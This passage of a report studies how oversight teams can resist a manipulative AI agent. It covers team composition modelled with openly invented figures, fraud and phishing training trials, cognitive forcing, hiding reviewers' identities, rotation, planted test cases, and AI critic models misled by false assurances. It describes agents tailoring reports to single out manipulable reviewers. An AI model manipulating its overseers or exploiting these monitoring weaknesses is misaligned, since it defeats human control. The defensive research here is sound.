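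Teams with more disagreement perform worse on average. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) pooled 268 samples of teams and found that performance had a correlation of −0.09 with disagreement about the task, −0.28 with personal conflict and −0.38 with conflict over status. The correlation for task disagreement varied widely, from about −0.48 to 0.30 in the middle 80 per cent of situations. Task disagreement was more harmful when it occurred alongside personal conflict.

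These results don't refute the experiments on dissent. Many of the teams rated their own performance, and members of a failing team may argue because it is failing. Many also did work that depends more on cooperation than on catching mistakes. Disagreement about the task hurt ratings of overall effectiveness more than it hurt other measures of performance, such as decision quality. Still, the results are a good reason not to expect much from diversity by itself. Differences between members protect a team only if they are relevant to the mistake it needs to catch and members can voice them without quarreling over rank.

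### Four teams compared

No experiment has compared different oversight teams facing a manipulative AI agent, so everything that follows is inference. Arithmetic can still show what each team would need in order to work. In the table below, which uses invented figures, every specialist yields 20 per cent of the time. Specialists of one school share the 10 per cent weakness from the first example, and specialists of rival schools share a 3 per cent weakness. The auditor yields 40 per cent of the time and the novice 50 per cent, but both do so independently of their colleagues.

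| Team | Wrong approvals if one objection blocks | Wrong approvals if a majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists of one school | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| Three specialists of rival schools | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| Two specialists of one school and an expert in deception or audit | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| Two specialists of one school and a novice | 5.6% | 20.0% |

When any member can veto a decision, adding a novice who is wrong half the time protects a team of two specialists from the same school better than adding a third. The two specialists both yield in 11.1 per cent of cases. A third lowers that only to 10.1 per cent, while the novice halves it. Under majority rule, the third specialist is the better addition, because two specialists who share a weakness can outvote a novice who doesn't.

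**Specialists of one school** share a vocabulary, work quickly and should be good at catching ordinary errors in their field. They also most resemble the single-group markets and the students who all preferred the same wrong pilot. A report that suits one member's views will probably suit the others'. Each may also trust a colleague's check instead of making her own, as in close-knit groups hit by affinity fraud. But specialists in the same field can still disagree. The ten AI safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed about research proposals barely more often than chance. Their disagreement could protect a team if it reflects different reasons, but not if it is mostly noise.

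**Specialists of rival schools** have the best support from research on dissent, because their disagreement is sincere and each can recognise technical flaws. For example, one might trust tests of a model's behaviour, while another wants evidence from inside the model. A report tailored to the first reviewer's preferences would leave the second's questions unanswered. The main risk is competition for status, which had the most negative association with performance in the meta-analysis. The specialists may also object to sound work out of loyalty to their own approach. If each wrongly blocked 20 per cent of sound reports instead of 10, the team would block 49 per cent of them instead of 27. Wikipedia's example suggests giving them agreed standards of evidence and putting more than one person on each side.

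**An expert in deception or audit** looks for different things from a subject specialist, such as who selected the evidence, whether anyone could have altered it and what the report leaves out. Project Alpha, in which young magicians fooled a physicist, supports including one, but it didn't compare teams, and none of the group experiments included an expert in deception. The auditor would also be alone, and Sommers put two Black jurors on each mixed jury partly because a lone minority member is especially likely to stay quiet or give in to the group. A lone dissenter was enough in the pilot experiment, but its members were students of equal standing. An auditor who can't follow the technical argument would need the authority to withhold approval until someone answers her questions.

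**Novices** might ask for explanations that specialists no longer think to give, and might lead specialists to prepare more carefully, as being in a racially mixed group seemed to do for White jurors. But inexperienced radiologists followed wrong AI advice more often than experienced ones, and a novice who accepts the agent's report adds no dissent. She may also defer to her colleagues. If she agreed with her two specialist colleagues 90 per cent of the time when both had been misled, the team would approve 10 per cent of misleading reports, and she would be barely more useful than a third specialist. If she wrongly objected to 30 per cent of sound work, a veto would block 43 per cent of it. Novices could be useful for asking questions, but they have the weakest case for a vote.

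Rival specialists and an auditor cover different gaps, so combining them may be better than choosing between them. With the invented figures above, two specialists of rival schools and an auditor would all yield in only 2.4 per cent of cases. That advantage depends on how the agent communicates with the team. If everyone reads the same report, wording it to satisfy one school may put off the other. If each reviewer discusses the evidence with the agent separately, the agent can adapt to each of them, and their differences protect the team only if they compare what it told them.

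## Trials of training and procedures that protect reviewers

A team that can't replace its members can still train them or change how they work. Researchers have tested training on tens of thousands of people, mostly against investment fraud and phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password). They have tested procedures much less, and hardly at all on people who oversee AI systems.

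### Lessons about fraud and persuasion

Burke and colleagues tested whether short online lessons about fraud make people less susceptible to it. Of 1,976 US adults, some read a short text about five techniques that fraudsters use, such as false expertise and artificial urgency. Others watched a three-minute video with the same content, and a control group had no lesson. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in each of three offers, two of which were fraudulent.

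| Average willingness to invest | No lesson | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Legitimate offer | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 |

The text lowered people's willingness to accept the fraudulent offers by 2.38 points and the legitimate one by only 0.63, so they mostly learned to tell them apart instead of distrusting everything. Six months later, only people who had received a second lesson after three months still did better than the control group.

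People with high financial literacy gained the most from the lesson. That is encouraging for expert reviewers, who could easily repeat a three-minute lesson every few months. However, participants had no money at stake, and the fraudulent offers used techniques that the lesson had just described.

Inoculation, a related method, exposes people to a weakened form of an argument so that they can resist a stronger one later. William McGuire and a colleague first tested it in 1961. *Sixty years later*, a replication with 679 people, found the effect again. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which the protection extended to arguments the treatment hadn't covered. Such broad protection would matter against an AI agent, because nobody can list its arguments in advance.

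Recognising a tactic doesn't always improve judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation helped participants identify emotional manipulation. They became better at judging what was true only if they were also prompted to think about accuracy. The researchers who studied BCG's consultants recommend training employees to recognise AI models' persuasive tactics, as Walsh reports, but they didn't test such training. Reviewers who took it might learn to recognise a tactic but still approve a report that used it.

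*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic against AI persuasion. In the tutorial, users play a language model going through its training, including RLHF. About half of the 274 participants took the tutorial, while the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to an AI agent that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without a specific cause, or promoted a particular hotel.

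The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent, but this estimate is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval: 4 to 65 per cent). In the control group, 32 per cent agreed to pay the agent that had no specific cause. The same reduction in odds would lower that share to about 22 per cent. Fan and colleagues didn't test participants again later.

Persuasion also fell when the agent was asking for a charity donation, so the tutorial may have made people harder to persuade of anything. If so, reviewers who took it would also reject more sound work. Participants rated their AI literacy higher after the tutorial, but this didn't explain why they resisted more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two preregistered studies that also support short lessons, in this case against political messages.

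### Phishing training at work

People may learn more from a lesson after finding out they have been fooled, as Sagarin and colleagues found in 2002 with misleading advertisements. Many employers use the same idea when they send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training for eight months on more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Staff who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, only an error message. The trained staff's failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email had a much larger effect, and failure rates in the control group ranged from about 2 to 31 per cent. Staff who had recently completed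 the annual security course did no better than staff who had taken it long before.

One reason is that few people used the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Staff who completed an interactive session had 19 per cent lower odds of failing later than those who didn't, but they may already have been more careful.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested mandatory training and still found no significant benefit. The study randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm to video lectures, lectures with interactive exercises, or no training, then sent each employee one simulated phishing email within three months. The control group was small, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

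*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result. Over a year of continuous training, the share of employees who fell for the emails dropped from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. But Ho and colleagues warn that failure rates can also fall because the emails get easier to spot, so such a programme needs an untrained comparison group.

Being caught by a fake phishing email may make some people less careful. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. The researchers estimate that clicking on one fake email and seeing the training page made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking. But people who engaged with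 the page were more likely to click again than people who dismissed it, possibly because they had learned that a mistake had no consequences. The effect largely disappeared when the page explained how the email appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts, or encouraged people to report suspicious messages.

The fraud lessons probably looked more effective because participants judged the offers minutes after the lesson and had nothing else to do, while the employees had other work and were next tested weeks or months later. An overseer's main task is to judge, which should help her, but she may have to do it under a deadline and long after her last lesson.

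Phishing tests can also lower morale, and Ho and colleagues cite evidence of stress and fatigue from too many warnings. Colleagues may be a better defence. In 36 to 55 per cent of the groups that Rozema and Davis compared, somebody reported a fake email before anyone clicked on it. Training did not significantly increase this share. Giving reviewers an easy way to warn each other reduces the chance that nobody catches a mistake, even if each reviewer is still as easy to fool.

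Teams could also try to reduce overconfidence without tricking anyone. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI model made people more intellectually humble. The effect was moderate (0.41 standard deviations) and was just as large two weeks later. However, the experiment didn't test whether humbler people resist manipulation, and a conversation about a reviewer's weaknesses would give an AI model more information that it could use to manipulate her.

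### The AI Act and awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias. The rule was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so organisations need to check which date applies to their systems. The rule covers particular high-risk uses and mostly does not cover people who decide whether to release general-purpose models.

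Some evidence suggests that awareness of automation bias reduces only one kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, whose crews missed as much as people working alone, also trained some participants about the bias. The training made people less likely to follow wrong directions from the automated system, but it did not help them notice problems the system had failed to flag. Meeting the Act's requirement could therefore still leave an overseer prone to missing such problems.

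Other evidence is weaker or negative. Warnings about biased autocomplete didn't protect people from it, and physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned worse after receiving wrong suggestions. Making reviewers aware of the risk takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but no trial has shown that it is enough to protect them.

### Judging before the AI does

Cognitive forcing means making people think for themselves before they can rely on advice, for example by asking for their decision before they see the AI's. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance on AI. In one such experiment, with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that forcing designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than ordinary AI explanations did, though people still accepted some. The designs helped people who enjoy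 effortful thinking the most, so they may work well for experts. Participants liked the most effective designs least.

An overseer who records her own verdict before reading the agent's report should be less likely to yield to it. Colleagues can also compare that verdict with her final one and ask what changed her mind. The main drawback is the extra time, though for long logs she could first judge just a random sample. She should keep her first verdict from the agent, which could otherwise write its report to agree with it. She may also defend that verdict out of pride, so the team needs to treat a change of mind as normal.

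Checking a report against outside sources is also meant to make reviewers less susceptible, but the freelancers who searched the web for 16 hours were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone. A team could therefore require an agent to link every claim to the raw evidence. This would make false claims easy to catch, but the reviewer would still need to choose some evidence herself to find what the agent left out.

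When several people review the same report, having them write separate verdicts keeps one person's mistake from spreading to the others before they have formed a view. This makes it more likely that someone catches the mistake, but it requires several full reviews instead of one. Reading out the verdicts first could make the discussion that follows less useful. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. Reviewers may do better to write down their verdicts, share the evidence they found and only then reveal the verdicts.

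### Limiting what an agent can learn about a reviewer

Hiding a reviewer's name and history from an agent should make tailored messages less effective. It could also reduce how often the agent tries to manipulate her, if it would otherwise single her out. Researchers have not tested this on human overseers, and the best evidence is indirect. Claude's answers shifted slightly with the user's identity, and models trained on simulated users' approval learned to single out those who could be manipulated into giving it.

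Hiding a reviewer's name protects her only partly, because a model can also infer what kind of person she is from her messages. Reviewers could make this harder by using a shared account, a fixed list of questions and an agent without memory of earlier sessions. But they would lose explanations suited to what they know, which can save an expert a lot of time. The organisation should still record who reviewed what, since hiding reviewers' identities from the agent doesn't require hiding them from colleagues.

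Rotation limits how long an agent and a reviewer work together. Many countries apply the same idea to auditing by requiring companies to change the partner in charge of their audit every few years. This is meant to keep the partner from becoming too close to the client and to bring in a new person to examine the accounts. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors in China made more corrections to companies' accounts in the last year before a mandatory change of partner and in the first year after it. The departing partner may have taken more care because a successor would soon look at the same accounts.

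Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) found no such benefit in the US. Audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and they found little sign that a new partner improved it. The two studies used different measures in countries with different rules, so rotation may help only under some conditions.

In AI oversight, rotating reviewers could make them less susceptible to manipulation and their mistakes more likely to be caught. But rotation loses expertise, because a new reviewer has to learn how a system normally behaves before she can notice something odd. Clearing an agent's memory of its reviewer would be cheaper and would keep an experienced reviewer in place, but no second person would look at her past approvals. A small field like AI safety may also have too few specialists to rotate often.

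### Test cases with known answers

A team can measure its reviewers' error rates by mixing reports with known flaws into their normal work. Airports do this with security staff by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The practice also counters people's tendency to miss rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If real manipulation is rare, reviewers may miss it partly because they seldom find any.

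The fake phishing emails were test cases of this kind, and they show that the results are hard to interpret. Rozema and Davis rated their emails on a standard scale of difficulty and found that 7.0 per cent of people clicked on easy ones and 15.0 per cent on hard ones. A reviewer's error rate therefore means little unless her colleagues saw equally difficult cases. One test also reveals little about a person. In the healthcare trial, about 10 per cent of the staff clicked on a typical email, but more than half of the staff clicked on at least one over the eight months.

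Measuring one reviewer's error rate takes many cases. Suppose she misses 10 per cent of flawed reports. In a test with 20 such reports, she would usually miss between zero and four, giving a measured rate of 0 to 20 per cent. With 100 reports, the range narrows to about 4 to 16 per cent, but at half an hour per report the test takes 50 hours of her time. It is more practical to pool a whole team's results and look for kinds of flaws that most members miss. The team could then add a check or a colleague to catch those flaws.

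The tests need to include sound reports as well as flawed ones. Reviewers should agree to the tests in advance and know that the results won't be used to punish them, or the programme may damage the trust it depends on. Most importantly, a low error rate on ordinary flaws doesn't show that a reviewer would resist a report tailored to her.

### AI models that criticise other models

A second AI model can read far more than a human reviewer and point out flaws the reviewer would miss. Walsh reports that the BCG researchers recommend such "judge agents", again without having tested them. OpenAI had tried the idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). Its critic models caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer of these false problems than the critic did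 alone.

A critic can catch a reviewer's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose a reviewer approves 20 per cent of misleading reports and a critic misses 30 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both fail on 6 per cent of them. If the critic misses 80 per cent of the reports that mislead the reviewer, both fail on 16 per cent, and the critic adds little. Such overlap is a concern with AI models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

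Critics may also be too ready to accept reassurance. Liu and Gao had AI models look for security flaws in code and gave them notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely assured the models that a missing safety check was present, while others raised false alarms about a check that was there. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

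The models could see the code and could have tested the assurances in the same way. A critic that reads an agent's claim that everything is fine might therefore repeat it to the human reviewer, who would then wrongly believe that two systems had checked it.

Telling the models to be suspicious of the notes didn't reliably help, much as awareness alone seems to do little for people. Changing the procedure worked better. When one model checked each note against the code in a separate step and then saw which notes were false, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance. Liu and Gao also cite a study in which keeping unverifiable comments away from a model protected it better than telling it to distrust them. An oversight team could do the same by giving the critic the logs without the agent's report. That takes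 more computing power but little of the reviewers' time, as long as they form their own view before reading the criticism.
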